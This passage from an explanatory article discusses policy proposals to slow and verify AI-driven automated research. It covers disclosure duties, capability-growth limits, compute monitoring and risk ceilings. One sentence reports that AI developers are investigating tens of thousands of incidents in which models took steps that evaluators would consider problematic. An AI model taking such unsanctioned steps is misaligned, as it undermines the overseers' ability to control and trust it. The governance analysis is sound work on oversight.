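| White House accord | Controls and audits, with no legal penalty for ignoring them |
| US restrictions on models | Limits on access or release, binding while in force |
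| US–China agreement | An incident channel and further talks, with no limit on AI |

None of these measures obliges a developer to keep automated research below a certain speed.

Chan and colleagues propose rules that would first give governments more information about companies' internal use of AI for research, because present reporting laws either don't adequately cover it or don't say what to report. Developers would disclose how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between people and compute, and what has gone wrong. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused any harm, but without a duty to report, the public learns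 of such incidents only if a company or a journalist reveals them.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, though they propose no numerical limits. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs, and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion to make conflict between countries less likely. In case an explosion happens anyway, the proposals include emergency plans, legal limits on the government's own use of AI and better defences against misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

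### Checking that others have slowed down

Countries are unlikely to slow down for long unless they can check that their rivals have done the same. Chan and colleagues cite several studies of how to verify AI agreements and call for more funding. The signatories of the July letter say the necessary tools don't yet exist. Compute is the most promising thing to monitor. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect large collections of chips, monitor their use and distinguish training a model from running a finished one.

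To enforce a complete stop, inspectors only have to establish that no chips are training or improving models, but to enforce the nine-month lag, they have to know which model does the research. This is harder to see from outside, because an AI agent uses a finished model whether it is designing a training method or writing software for a customer. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself, which a rival country would be reluctant to show them. Even in METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, the company kept much of the evidence from the public.

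A ceiling on risk is the hardest rule to check, because nobody can measure the monthly chance of catastrophe. Independent assessors would have to estimate it, and they could easily disagree about whether it was 0.5% or 2%. The ceiling also has to be lower than might seem necessary, because risk accumulates across companies and months. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be about 42%.

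Better algorithms will make any agreement harder to verify over time. If software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a secret project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 2,500 in two years. An agreement that relied on finding large data centres would have to cover smaller ones each year or also restrict research on algorithms, some of which a small team can do without a large data centre.
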